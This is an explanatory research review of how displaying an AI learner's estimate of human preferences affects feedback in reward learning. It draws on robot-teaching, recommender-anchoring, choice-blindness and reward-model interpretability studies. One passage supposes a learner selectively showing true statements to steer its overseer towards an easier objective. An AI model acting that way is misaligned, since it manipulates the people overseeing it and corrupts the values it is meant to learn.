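The group without explanations still had indirect evidence of the scouts' current estimate, because the scouts always proposed the plan that was best by that estimate. The researchers hoped people would infer the scouts' values from these plans, but this group became no better at estimating those values during the game. This counts against Fisac and colleagues' assumption that a person can work out a robot's belief from its behaviour, at least in a game this complicated.

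It is harder to tell why explanations helped the scouts learn. An explanation that a route saves time reveals what the scouts value, but it also describes the route. Commanders could have used this description to judge the proposal better without considering the scouts' beliefs. Similarly, labeling one set of notes as missing two decisions would help the manager choose between the sets even if the label revealed nothing about the assistant's estimate.

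The scouts' learning method may also have increased the difference. All the groups taught the same pedagogic learner, and people who didn't know its estimate were less able to choose replies that would correct it, so the learner may have read too much into their answers. A literal learner might have shown a smaller benefit from explanations. The researchers also excluded 13 of 148 participants as outliers before making these comparisons, which can make differences between groups look more reliable than they are.

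### Correcting the teacher's picture

The most useful thing to show may depend on what the teacher already believes about the learner. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) studies this when several people teach the same robot. Each person's beliefs about what the robot knows go out of date while someone else is teaching, which the paper calls drift.

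Suppose the manager thinks that the assistant is still considering every cut-off for listing spending decisions from $1 to $1,000. Meanwhile, a colleague has taught it to leave out a $500 purchase, so only cut-offs from $501 to $1,000 remain. If all the cut-offs are equally likely, the drift in bits is

D = log₂(possibilities in the teacher's picture ÷ possibilities the learner still considers)

which is log₂(1,000 ÷ 500), or 1. If the manager now gives the colleague's lesson again, they expect it to rule out half the possibilities, which is also one bit, but it rules out none. Mirenzi and Admoni prove that, when lessons contain no errors and the teacher's picture is merely out of date,

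bits a lesson delivers ≥ bits the teacher expects − D

Drift can therefore waste part or all of a lesson. If the assistant displayed "the cut-off is above $500", the manager would have an up-to-date picture of what it had learned without using a lesson. Displaying its average estimate of about $750 would not tell the manager which lessons it had already learned.

In simulations, four teachers took turns teaching a robot how much to value each feature of a task. When the teachers always knew what the robot believed, they needed about 0.8 lessons per feature to reach a set level of accuracy. With no display, they needed about 1.1. With a display that corrected the largest error in the current teacher's idea of the robot's beliefs, they needed 0.95. A summary of the robot's average belief helped when there were ten features, but with 20 or more it was no better than showing nothing.

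A robot that chose its own questions needed about 1.6 lessons per feature. Even teachers with an outdated picture of what the robot had inferred needed fewer. This partly answers the objection that a learner could ask for the lessons it needs. But the simulated teachers knew the objective exactly and could show any comparison they liked.

The researchers then asked 101 people to teach a robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. A picture showed the participants the correct arrangement. In each lesson, they built a better and a worse arrangement. They gave two lessons per turn. Before each turn, a simulated second teacher also gave two lessons, which the participants couldn't see. In two of the conditions, before each of the participant's lessons, the robot showed a pair of arrangements and marked the one it preferred. The pair represented either the robot's average belief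 or the correction it expected the participant to need most. Before continuing, participants had to put the message into their own words or say they weren't sure.

With corrections, the robot ended significantly closer to the true objective than with no display or a display of its average belief. The effects were small, at 0.30 standard deviations of the within-participant differences compared with no display and 0.24 compared with the average belief. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 62% of people would get a better result with corrections than with no display.

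The final result also included the second teacher's lessons. When Mirenzi and Admoni counted only the progress made during participants' own lessons, corrections were still significantly better than no display but not significantly better than the average belief. The planned comparisons didn't test whether showing the average belief was better than showing nothing. That comparison matters most for this report's manager, who would most likely see a plain summary of the estimate.

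A related experiment produced weaker results. *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) compared feedback chosen to correct teachers' beliefs with feedback chosen without considering those beliefs. The 30 participants rated the corrective feedback as significantly more useful, but its effects on the teaching were mostly marginal or absent.

To choose a correction, the learner also needs a model of what the teacher believes. The simulated teachers matched that model exactly, but real people may forget a lesson or misread a display. A learner with something to gain from the feedback could also, even if allowed to show only true statements, choose the ones that steer the overseer towards an easier objective, much as the child in Armstrong and colleagues' example chooses which parent to ask.

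### Questions that also reveal

When the system chooses the comparisons, as it usually does in RLHF, the questions themselves can serve as a display. Habibian and colleagues designed a robot that chooses questions partly for what it will learn and partly for what they will reveal. It picks the question Q with the highest score:

score(Q) = I(Q) + w × b(z)

I(Q) is the information the robot expects to gain from the answer, measured as the expected fall in its uncertainty about the person's objective. After lesson x in the meeting notes example, another pair like the one in x would be expected to provide 0.12 bits, and a pair like the one in y 0.53 bits. The second term, b(z), is the probability the person would assign to the robot's actual state of learning, z, after seeing the question. The weight w sets how much this second term counts.

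To calculate b(z), the robot needs a model of how people interpret questions. Habibian and colleagues assume that people expect the options in a question to resemble what the robot has learned:

P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ, σ) − z‖²)

where μ and σ are the average and spread of each feature across the options, and z contains the average and spread that the robot's own belief would produce. The person is assumed to combine the last few questions in this way. If every option stacks the dishes but some carry them higher than others, the person should conclude that the robot understands stacking but not height.

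For the robot that is unsure about height, a good compromise is to show two movements that both stack the dishes. One stays close to the table, and the other starts high and comes down at the end. The robot learns about height from the person's choice, and the person can see from the question that the robot already knows where the dishes go.

In simulations, people learned no more about the robot's learning from questions chosen only for information than from random ones, and the robot learned no faster from questions chosen only to reveal its learning than from random ones. Choosing questions for both purposes did about as well on each measure as the better of the two single-purpose methods.

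Two small studies with a real robot arm, each with ten people, gave similar results. In the first, participants found the combined questions easier to answer and more revealing than questions chosen only for information. They rated the robot's final behaviour about the same with both kinds of question.

In one task of the second study, participants could stop teaching once they thought the robot was ready, with a limit of 12 questions. The robot was typically ready after two to four. With the combined questions, people stopped after about six, but with questions chosen only for information, they never felt confident enough to stop, so they answered all 12. In another task, the researchers prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. People who saw the combined questions noticed that it hadn't learned this, while those who saw the questions chosen only for information were unsure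 about everything, including what the robot had learned.

The robot did not learn any faster here, but people benefited from knowing when to stop and what was missing. There may also be a drawback later in teaching. Habibian and colleagues prove that if a person's preferences are fixed and their answers are consistent with them, the robot expects to learn less from each answer and increasingly chooses questions only for what they reveal about what it has learned. Both options then resemble what it already believes. If it has confidently learned to put the dishes in the wrong place, both options may show the same mistake. The person can see the mistake but can't correct it by choosing either option, so they would need another way to reply.

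### Where the objectives came from

The experiments differ in what people saw without the tested display, and in whether people taught an objective of their own.

| Study | Display tested | What the comparison group saw | Source of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Predicted choice, with or without confidence | Nothing | Assigned sorting rules |
| Li and colleagues | Uncertainty or score | The program's play | The aim of Tetris |
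| Merker and colleagues | Learned behaviour or an uncertain feature | Nothing | Four assigned goals |
| Yuan and colleagues | Reasons for proposals | Proposals based on the estimate | Assigned percentages |
| Mirenzi and Admoni | Average belief or a correction | Nothing | An assigned arrangement |
| Habibian and colleagues | Questions chosen partly to reveal learning | Questions chosen only for information | Participants' own preferences |

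Researchers have good reason to assign objectives, because they can't measure how close a learner has come to the truth without knowing the truth, and there is no answer key for a person's own values. But an assigned objective also protects people from being influenced by the display. Yuan and colleagues kept the correct percentages on the screen throughout the game, and Mirenzi and Admoni showed a picture of the correct arrangement, so participants who forgot the objective or began to doubt it could check it again.

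A manager who has never decided how long the notes should be has only the assistant's estimate to look at. These experiments assigned people an objective, which should keep λ, the pull of the display, close to zero in the earlier model of a manager who reports a preferred length. They therefore measure how much a display helps people choose and give lessons, but leave out most of the harm that advocates of blind feedback worry about. They can't show whether a display changes people's own values. Experiments on anchoring offer more direct evidence about that.

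An assigned objective doesn't prevent every kind of bias, because a display can distort feedback by giving people a second target. Li and colleagues' trainers all had the same aim in Tetris, yet the uncertainty bar changed what feedback they gave.

Habibian and colleagues let people teach a robot their own preferences, but their measures couldn't detect a change in those preferences. Participants judged whether the robot had learned what they wanted only after they had seen its questions. Someone who had come to like the movements in those questions would have been as satisfied as someone whose original preference the robot had learned. One participant changed their preferences several times while teaching, but the study doesn't show whether the robot's questions contributed.

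## How far a displayed estimate moves people's judgements

The closest evidence on what happens when people see an estimate of their own values comes from recommender systems. When a film service predicts a user's rating, it makes a small estimate of their values, and the rating the user then gives is feedback. Unlike participants in studies with assigned objectives, these users have no correct answer to check the estimate against, only their own taste.

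### Ratings that follow predictions

In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues asked people to rate films they had already rated. With no prediction on the screen, people's new ratings were highly consistent with their earlier ones. When the screen showed a "prediction" one point above or below the earlier rating, their new ratings moved in that direction. People rated towards the prediction whether or not it was accurate. They could detect systems that manipulated predictions, but this apparently didn't stop the predictions from influencing their ratings.

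These people were remembering films from the past, so the prediction may have filled gaps in their memory. Adomavicius and colleagues ruled this out in three experiments by collecting ratings straight after people had watched or read something. They described the experiments at the *RecSys 2011 Workshop on Human Decision Making in Recommender Systems*, whose proceedings Felfernig, Chen and Mandl edited, and later in a journal article, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*

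In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known comedy and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. Before watching, some saw a recommender system's prediction that they would give it 4.5 stars, and others saw a prediction of 1.5. The researchers had made up both numbers. The first group's ratings averaged 3.48 and the second group's 2.78, while people who saw no prediction averaged 3.22. A three-star difference in the displayed prediction therefore moved ratings by 0.70 stars. In the earlier model of a manager who reports a preferred length, that is a pull (λ) of 0.23.

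The second experiment used a real recommender system to predict how 197 people would rate a show they hadn't seen. The researchers displayed the prediction unchanged, raised it by 1.5 stars, lowered it by 1.5 stars or hid it. Relative to the system's real prediction, ratings were 0.52 stars higher after a raised prediction than after a lowered one, a pull of 0.17 stars for each star of difference between the displayed predictions. Showing the real prediction didn't change the average rating. But ratings were already close to that prediction on average, so a strong pull towards it could have moved individual ratings while hardly changing the average.

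The pull of 0.35 mentioned earlier comes from the third experiment, with 61 people and 100 jokes. Each person rated 50 jokes, then saw predictions for 40 more, 30 of which the researchers had shifted. Lowering the prediction by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 stars left ratings 0.23, 0.41 and 0.53 stars below the real prediction. Raising it by the same amounts left them 0.07, 0.28 and 0.53 stars above. The effect grew with the size of the shift, and the researchers found no significant departure from a straight line.

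The effect varied between people. The correlation between the shift and the resulting change in rating, calculated separately for each person, averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87. With so few jokes per person, chance alone would spread 61 such correlations from roughly 0 to 0.7, so people seem to differ, but by less than the range suggests.

Displayed predictions influence people even when their judgements have financial consequences, unlike ratings. In an experiment described in a later review by Adomavicius and colleagues, people could buy songs at a price they named themselves. Raising the displayed prediction by one star raised the price they were willing to pay by almost 20%, even when they had to listen to a sample first. The review also reports that other users' average ratings biased people about as much as personal predictions did. Telling a manager what most managers prefer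 may therefore be no safer than showing the assistant's estimate of that manager's own preferences.

### Whether people discount a weak estimate

An assistant that has seen only three of the manager's choices could say so, and the manager might then give its estimate less weight. The first experiment tested a similar warning by telling some participants that the recommender system was in early development and that its prediction was tentative. Their ratings averaged 3.08 after a high prediction and 2.83 after a low one, a gap of 0.25 that was not significant. Without the warning, there was a significant gap of 0.70. The researchers concluded that the effect depends on how reliable people think the system is.

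The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The relevant comparison is between the two gaps, which differ by 0.45 stars. The published averages and spreads imply a standard error of about 0.35 for that difference, so chance could easily produce it. The warning may well help, but the experiment had too few people to show it.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether people learn to distrust a system by seeing it fail. They asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the figures to control the errors. The first three figures were all wrong for half the participants and all right for the rest. This made no meaningful difference to how people judged the next seven.

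People may have judged each figure afresh, or they may have arrived with opinions about AI that three examples couldn't change. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Fewer than half of the participants had filled in a survey about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Among those who had, people with more favourable attitudes missed more of the AI's errors and were less accurate overall. But something else about these people could explain the correlation.

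### Numbers, stars and bars

The format of a display also affects how far it moves people's judgements. In *Reducing Recommender System Biases* (2019), Adomavicius and colleagues gave people predicted ratings for jokes in seven formats, after raising or lowering some of the predictions by one star. The table gives the gap between people's ratings after raised and lowered predictions. Those predictions were two stars apart, so the shift in ratings per star is half the gap.

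| Format of the prediction | Gap in ratings (stars) | Pull (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| Precise number | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Vague number | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Stars only | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Stars and a number | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Precise graphic | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Vague graphic | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Binary | 0.45 | 0.22 |

Every display format biased people's ratings. Graphic displays biased them significantly less than numbers did, but making a display vaguer had no detectable effect on the bias. "About two pages" would therefore probably influence the manager as much as "2.0 pages".

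In the earlier model of a self-confirming estimate, 17% of the initial error remains after ten reports if the pull is 0.22, compared with 26% if it is 0.40 and 9% if feedback is blind.

A second experiment suggests that whether people answer in the same form as the display matters more than whether the display is a number or a graphic. People saw predictions as either numbers or graphics and gave their own ratings in either form. The gap between ratings after raised and lowered predictions averaged 0.75 stars when the two forms matched and 0.52 when they differed. After the researchers accounted for matching, numbers no longer biased people significantly more than graphics did. People in the first experiment may have followed numbers more closely partly because they were answering with numbers.

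### AI suggestions in labelling

Labelling tasks also resemble reward learning in that developers use the labels to train models. Developers often save time by having an AI suggest a label for a person to accept or correct. Schroeder and colleagues' experiment with vaccine quotes showed that such suggestions can change the labels a great deal. *Bias in the Loop* shows how the effort of disagreeing with a suggestion affects people's answers, but it can't measure the total effect of seeing suggestions because it had no group that worked without them.

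In Beck and colleagues' study, half the participants could reject an AI's figure with one click, while the other half also had to enter the correct value. The second group rejected fewer figures, so they missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the first group, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no meaningful effect either.

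The extra work therefore did no net harm in this task, but it changed the kind of mistake people made. If a manager can accept the assistant's estimate with one click but has to type a correction, the manager will accept some estimates only to save effort. Those estimates would then seem to have the manager's approval even if seeing them did not change what the manager wanted.

The kind of error mattered far more than any of these conditions. People caught 82% of spelling mistakes in the figures, but only 31% of errors they had to understand the counting rules to recognise. Overseers may similarly notice an odd word in a description of their values but miss a wrong idea behind it.

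In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) compared different kinds of AI help for people checking whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The AI checker judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided people. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%.

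The researchers therefore kept the checker's answer when it was confident and sent the other sentences to people. They tested ten forms of help on those sentences, using different combinations of search results, selected evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. Showing people the checker's explanation, verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much. Search results and quoted evidence alone helped when the checker was right and didn't hurt when it was wrong. With this kind of help, the combined system reached 91.3%, against 89.3% when people worked unaided.

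The equivalent for meeting notes would be to show the manager the choices behind the estimate instead of the estimate itself. The screen might list three times the manager picked the longer notes, and leave out the conclusion that the manager values completeness. The manager could then decide whether those choices were typical. Jain and colleagues' result makes this worth trying, but it comes from a task with right answers. Evidence about a sentence also comes from outside the rater, whereas a list of the manager's own past choices could also encourage the manager to stay consistent with them.

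Jain and colleagues also found that as people got better at checking facts with practice, quoted evidence stopped improving their accuracy, and the forms of help that pointed most strongly to an answer began to reduce it. A display that helps a new overseer could therefore make an experienced one less accurate.

### Defending the wrong choice

Research on choice blindness suggests that overseers may not notice when a displayed estimate of their values is wrong, which would weaken one argument for showing it. In experiments by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers secretly swapped the photos before asking them to explain their choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Many confidently explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. When researchers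 altered people's stated moral and political attitudes instead, people noticed between 33% and 50% of the changes.

Wu tested the same effect in the kind of work that produces RLHF data. Fifty people chose the better of two AI responses, then saw their chosen response again and explained what was good about it. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected response as if they had chosen it. People missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

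In one case, a participant chose a response that explained why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which called Lucifer itself a planet. The participant praised this response as specific and accurate.

Some people were more aware of the swaps than their answers suggested. Some didn't object to a swap but gave an explanation that matched the response they had originally chosen. Nine people reported no swaps while working but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. A system that records only whether the overseer objects would miss this awareness.

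The 91% probably overstates how often a manager would accept a false account of their own values. Wu's participants were judging unfamiliar text, and the page no longer showed the other response for comparison. They may also have had little preference to remember, since their choices matched the existing labels for the same pairs only 56.1% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. People notice changes to their moral attitudes more often than changes to their choice of face, so they seem less likely to accept a false account of views that are settled.

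Even so, a display that tells overseers what they "preferred" is risky, because they may accept a mistaken summary of their past choices if it looks familiar enough. The designer could reduce this risk by keeping the original pair on the screen and marking the manager's actual choice, so the manager doesn't have to remember it.

### Where a small pull matters most

A display should influence close calls the most. Suppose it adds 0.5 to β times the difference in value in favour of one set of notes. If the manager was equally likely to pick either set, the chance of picking the favoured one rises from 50% to 62%. If the manager already had a 90% chance of picking it, the chance rises only to 94%.

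Wu's experiments with reward models suggest that errors on close calls are especially harmful. Wu trained two kinds of model after reversing some of the labels in a standard set of human preferences. The models learned almost nothing when the reversed labels were the 30% with the smallest difference in score, but they still learned most of what they otherwise would have when the reversed labels were the 30% with the largest difference. Anchoring would reverse only some of the close calls, so this test is harsher, but it shows that a display can do serious damage without changing any obvious judgements.

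The damage can also be hard to see if developers check only the share of pairs that a model ranks correctly. When Wu reversed 10% of labels at random, that share fell by less than one percentage point. But the average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected responses fell by half once 16% of labels were wrong for one model and 33% for the other.

### Corruption, construction or information

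Researchers often call the effect of a display a bias, which assumes that people had a preference for it to distort. Suppose the manager asks for notes of 2.6 pages after seeing an estimate of two. There are at least three ways to interpret this:

- **Corruption.** The manager wants three pages, and the display has pulled the answer away from that.
- **Construction.** The manager had no settled view, and has formed one partly from what was on the screen.
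- **Information.** The manager has learned something useful, perhaps that they usually picked shorter notes in the past, and has sensibly changed their answer.

The learner should correct for the display in the first case. In the second, there is no earlier preference to recover. In the third, recovering the old answer would mean discarding a better one. Even then, a learner that treats the new answer as independent evidence counts the old choices twice, as explained in the case for blind feedback.

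None of these explains all the evidence. Cosley and colleagues' participants gave consistent ratings when they saw no prediction, which suggests that the predictions distorted something fairly settled. But they may have been remembering their earlier ratings rather than how much they liked the films. About 30% of the shift disappeared when people answered in a different format from the display. The format of an answer shouldn't change how funny a joke is, so this part of the shift also looks like corruption.

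Choice blindness fits better with the view that people construct their preferences. Wu cites earlier experiments in which misreporting people's choices between faces influenced their later choices, and others in which reversing their reported political attitudes changed how they intended to vote. If a false account of what someone wants can change what they want later, removing the display won't restore the original preference.

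If people treat a displayed estimate as information, they might discount one from a system described as tentative, but the evidence that they do is weak. People also followed made-up predictions. This wasn't necessarily unreasonable, because the researchers had told them that the predictions came from a system that knew their tastes. But it does mean that people can't easily tell a useful estimate from an arbitrary one by checking it against their own experience.

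A longer experiment could separate these readings. Managers would first state their preferred length on two occasions without seeing an estimate, to show how settled their preference was. The researchers would then randomly assign each manager to see the assistant's real estimate, a shifted estimate or none, and ask again. Weeks later, the managers would answer once more without seeing an estimate, and the researchers would record which notes the managers actually used.

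| Reading | Blind answers before the display | Blind answer weeks after a shifted display | What later use of the notes would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Close together | Returns to the earlier answers | The earlier answers were a better guide |
| Construction | Scattered | Stays near the display | Managers use the length they saw, even if it was arbitrary |
| Information | Close together or scattered | Stays near the display until experience contradicts it | The real estimate helped and the shifted one didn't |

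Researchers could shift the displayed estimate without lying to the manager. They could train two copies of the assistant on different halves of the manager's past choices and randomly display one copy's estimate. The two estimates would usually differ, but each would be what that copy actually estimated.

Most experiments on predicted ratings end too early to distinguish these readings. In their review, Adomavicius and colleagues note that there is little research on whether the bias lasts, and suggest measuring it after delays from a day to a month. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2021) planned a longer field experiment that randomly varies which films people see recommended, to separate the ways recommendations affect what they watch. Researchers could use the same approach to study how predictions affect what people say they like.

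### Answering before seeing the estimate

The simplest remedy is to record the manager's answer before showing the estimate. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on an AI's advice when they had to make an initial decision before seeing it. In the comedy experiment, some people saw the prediction after the episode had ended but before they rated it. It still moved their ratings by 0.55 stars, not significantly less than when they saw it before watching. The display therefore has to wait until the person has answered, even if they have already experienced what they are judging.

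The manager could also revise the answer after seeing the estimate, which would roughly measure the estimate's influence. If the manager first asks for three pages, sees an estimate of two and changes the answer to 2.6, the answer has moved 40% of the way to the estimate. But people who have just given an answer may stick to it, so this could understate the influence on someone who saw the estimate first. The learner should also keep the first answer, since the display may have affected the second.

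This order protects only the current answer. The manager may see "two pages" after one lesson and remember it in the next. Designers could reduce this effect by collecting answers in batches and showing the estimate between batches, but the manager may still remember it.

### Showing what to teach without predicting the answer

A display could help the manager choose a lesson without suggesting what the answer should be. Adomavicius and colleagues review some evidence for this from research on recommendation lists. When a list showed predicted ratings beside the items, people's later ratings moved towards the predictions. When it only marked the items as recommended, the researchers found no discernible bias.

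The assistant could similarly tell the manager that it needs an example about length, without saying what length it expects. Merker and colleagues' robot did much the same when it named the feature it was uncertain about. The manager still learns which lesson to give, which is one of the main benefits of a display. But the manager can't tell from this, or from any display of uncertainty alone, when the assistant is confidently wrong.

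Changing the estimate's format is a weaker remedy, but researchers have tested it more directly. If the manager answers with a number, the display could use a bar, or the other way round. The experiments on jokes suggest that this would reduce the estimate's influence on the manager's answer without removing it. But if the display hides detail and shows only "short", the manager can't tell whether the assistant expects one page or two.

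### Hiding the estimate at random

A system could also hide the estimate for a random share of lessons, as the experiments on predicted ratings did to measure bias, and could keep doing so throughout its use. Answers given without seeing the estimate would be safe to train on, and comparing them with the others would show how much the estimate influenced people.

Measuring the pull on one person takes many ratings. Suppose ratings typically vary by about one star, as they did in the experiments, and the estimate is one star away from the truth. A pull of 0.35 would then shift the person's ratings by an average of 0.35 stars. The system would need about 130 ratings with the display and 130 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that shift. It would need four times as many if the estimate were only half a star off. Pooling people would mean fewer ratings from each person, but it would measure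 only their average pull.

It would be easier to train the learner only on lessons given without the display, and to use the displayed ones just to decide what to ask next. The learner then wouldn't need to know how far the display moves the manager's answers. The drawback is that it would learn nothing from answers given with the display on, though the manager would still have to spend time on them.

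### Correcting the data afterwards

Statistical correction would let the learner use every answer, but it has done poorly in tests. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) tested an algorithm that adjusted ratings known to be biased and called this approach "very problematic", probably because the bias varies so much between users and items. The paper recommends preventing the bias when people give their ratings.

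A more recent method reduces the weight of suspicious answers instead of trying to work out what people would have said. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, change β, the reliability in the choice rule from the first section, for each comparison. A language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the person's choice. The learner then uses

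β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k × (t − D)))

where t is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with a 20% chance of bias gets a β of 0.95, and one with an 80% chance gets 0.05. If the two options differ in value by 2.2, the learner expects the better one to win 89% of the time in the first case and 53% in the second. A choice with a β of 0.05 therefore has almost no effect on the estimate.

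Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger errors such as the gambler's fallacy. They simulated annotators who favoured the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. Models trained with the adjusted β chose the correct answer significantly more often than models trained in the usual way, and performed no worse on unrelated tasks.

The method suits these questions because the biased answer contains a recognisable mistake, but a manager's request for two pages doesn't, whether it reflects a real preference or the number on the screen. A judge that knew what the screen had shown could be suspicious of agreement with it, but would then discount the manager's honest agreement too. It would still give disagreements full weight, so random errors in them could push a correct estimate away from the truth.

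Reducing the weight of every answer equally wouldn't help either. If the display pulls all the answers towards two pages, their weighted average is still too close to two, and the learner just takes longer to reach it.

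## Whether a learned objective can be shown faithfully and understood

Most experiments so far used small learners whose estimates were a few weights or a list of possible rules, so researchers could read an estimate directly and display it. A language model contains no such list. Anyone who wants to show an overseer what it has learned must first work that out, and the answer could be easy to understand but wrong.

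### Explaining a list of weights

Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah of MIT have studied the simpler case in detail. They consider reward functions that add up weighted features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Here φ₁(s) is how much of the first feature a situation s has, and w₁ is how much that feature matters. For the meeting notes, the features might be completeness, brevity and a formal tone. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) argues that people can teach a robot more efficiently if they know where its knowledge has gaps.

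A designer could show people a reward function's weights, demonstrate the behaviour they produce, or merge related features into a few broader ones. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared many kinds of explanation. The more features a reward function had, the less well people understood it and the harder they found the work. Showing the reward information directly was effective however many features there were, but showing all or nearly all of it added to people's workload. Merging features was the next most effective method, and it reduced workload when there were many features.

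Understanding a reward function can mean two things. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) proposes four measures of how closely a person's idea of a reward function matches the robot's, and finds that they reflect two components, feature alignment (agreement about which features matter and how much) and policy alignment (agreement about what to do).

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, use one measure of each:

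feature ranking = rankings of two features that appear in both lists ÷ rankings that appear in either list

best demonstration = 1 − [R(best) − R(person's)] ÷ [R(best) − R(worst)]

Suppose the assistant ranks completeness first, brevity second and formality third, while the manager thinks it ranks formality above brevity. They agree on two pairs of features and disagree on the third. The disputed pair counts twice in the total, once for each ordering, so the score is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. The manager then writes the notes they think the assistant would like best. If the worst possible notes are worth 0 to the assistant, the best 10 and the manager's 9, the second score is 0.9. This manager can predict the assistant's behaviour well enough to decide whether to rely on it, but might try to correct the wrong weight.

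Sanneman and colleagues also studied how much detail a display can leave out. Suppose the assistant values notes of one, two, three and four pages at 2, 4, 9 and 9 points. A display could group them as "one or two pages" and "three or four pages", with averages of 3 and 9. The average squared error would be 0.5. Grouping them by odd and even page counts would be just as simple, but the error would be 9.25. The researchers call this error "distortion".

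In their main experiment, 45 people saw maps that grouped the squares of a grid in different ways, some by the squares' rewards and others by irrelevant properties such as the column. Greater distortion went with worse feature rankings (correlations of −0.83 and −0.97 in the two kinds of grid) and worse performance on best demonstration (−0.68 and −0.63). More complex maps significantly increased workload in one of the grids. In a second experiment, which used colours, greater distortion still went with worse feature rankings but was not significantly related to performance on demonstrations. The researchers note that the colour displays were more complicated.

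A short display can therefore still be useful if it groups things the learner values similarly. But these researchers could calculate distortion only because they had written the reward function themselves.

In what Sanneman calls "transparent value alignment," a robot infers people's goals and explains what it has inferred so that they can teach it better. Her experiments support the claim that people can understand such explanations, but they measured understanding and workload, not how well people taught the robot afterward. Few researchers have studied even whether people understand the explanations. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review, mentions two studies in which people explored a system or interacted with it to assess alignment, one of them by Sanneman and Shah.

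### What a language model has instead

A reward model for a chatbot takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. It calculates that number with millions or billions of weights, none of which stands for "brevity". The number also means little by itself, because only the differences between scores matter under the Bradley–Terry model. Adding 100 to every response's score would leave the predictions unchanged.

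The chatbot is a separate network, and training on these scores may not teach it to pursue what the reward model was meant to measure. For example, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) report in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that annotators for a widely used dataset disliked responses that expressed uncertainty. The annotators may have just wanted helpful answers, but a model trained on their choices could learn never to admit uncertainty.

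A description of what "the AI" has learned could therefore refer to the data, the reward model or the chatbot, and be true of one but false of another. Such a description also differs from a published specification. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, so it would read the same even if training had failed to produce that behavior.

The manager's written instruction to keep the meeting notes to one page is a specification. If the assistant infers from the manager's edits that they seem to prefer about two pages, that is an estimate. Comparing the two is useful because a mismatch means either that the assistant has misread the edits or that the manager doesn't follow their own rule.

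### Scores on examples

The most direct display shows how the reward model scores particular responses. If the model scores the short summary 2.2 points above the long one, it predicts a 90% chance that the manager will pick the short one. The display is faithful for that pair because it shows what the model calculates, but the manager has to guess how the model would score summaries of other notes.

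Examples can still be more useful than the objective itself. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) asked practitioners to choose between reward functions. When they saw only the functions, they picked the one that would produce better behaviour 65% of the time. When they also saw a score for how well each function agreed with human preferences about behaviour, they did so 93% of the time, and their average workload rating fell from 3.19 to 1.96. Many found it hard to tell from a formula what a system would do, even though they were experts and the functions were short enough to read. They also commonly said the score alone was not enough.

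Researchers can look inside a reward model for patterns, called features, that respond to particular kinds of text. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) finds too many features for people to interpret them all by hand, so GPT-4o labels each one after reading the texts that activate it. Feature 60427, for example, responds to privacy, respect and responsible communication. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues separate features that developers want a reward model to respond to from those they don't, and propose ways to measure the features' effect on it. Such tools can help a developer find a fault, but an overseer can't read tens of thousands of labels before making the next comparison.

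### Principles extracted from choices

A list of written principles is much shorter. In constitutional AI, developers write principles and use them to guide training. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) instead derives principles from people's choices. A language model proposes principles that would explain the choices, and the method groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group and tests them against the data. The researchers then give a language model the principles that pass and measure how many of the original choices it reproduces.

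Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, applied this method to three datasets using six sets of language models. A language model given the extracted principles predicted 64.5% of choices that the method hadn't seen, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple vote, in which each principle counted for the response it favoured, predicted 60.7% and agreed with the language model only 73.4% of the time.

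The principles did constrain the answers, since two methods with these accuracies would agree only about 53% of the time if their errors were unrelated. But a list of principles doesn't determine how to resolve conflicts between them. In the running example, "the manager wants brief notes" and "the manager wants complete notes" are both true. Neither determines whether an extra decision is worth an extra page, so the assistant and the manager could accept the same list and expect different notes.

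The wording of a principle also leaves room for disagreement. Different language models applying the same principle to the same pair agreed on which response it favoured 73.0% of the time, compared with 80.5% for repeated use of the same model. Clifford and colleagues filtered out weak principles and rewrote others using examples where they had failed. Agreement between the language model and the vote rose to 78.4%, but its accuracy rose by only one percentage point. These tests used only programs as readers, so they don't show how closely a human overseer's reading would match a model's.

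### Features in preference data

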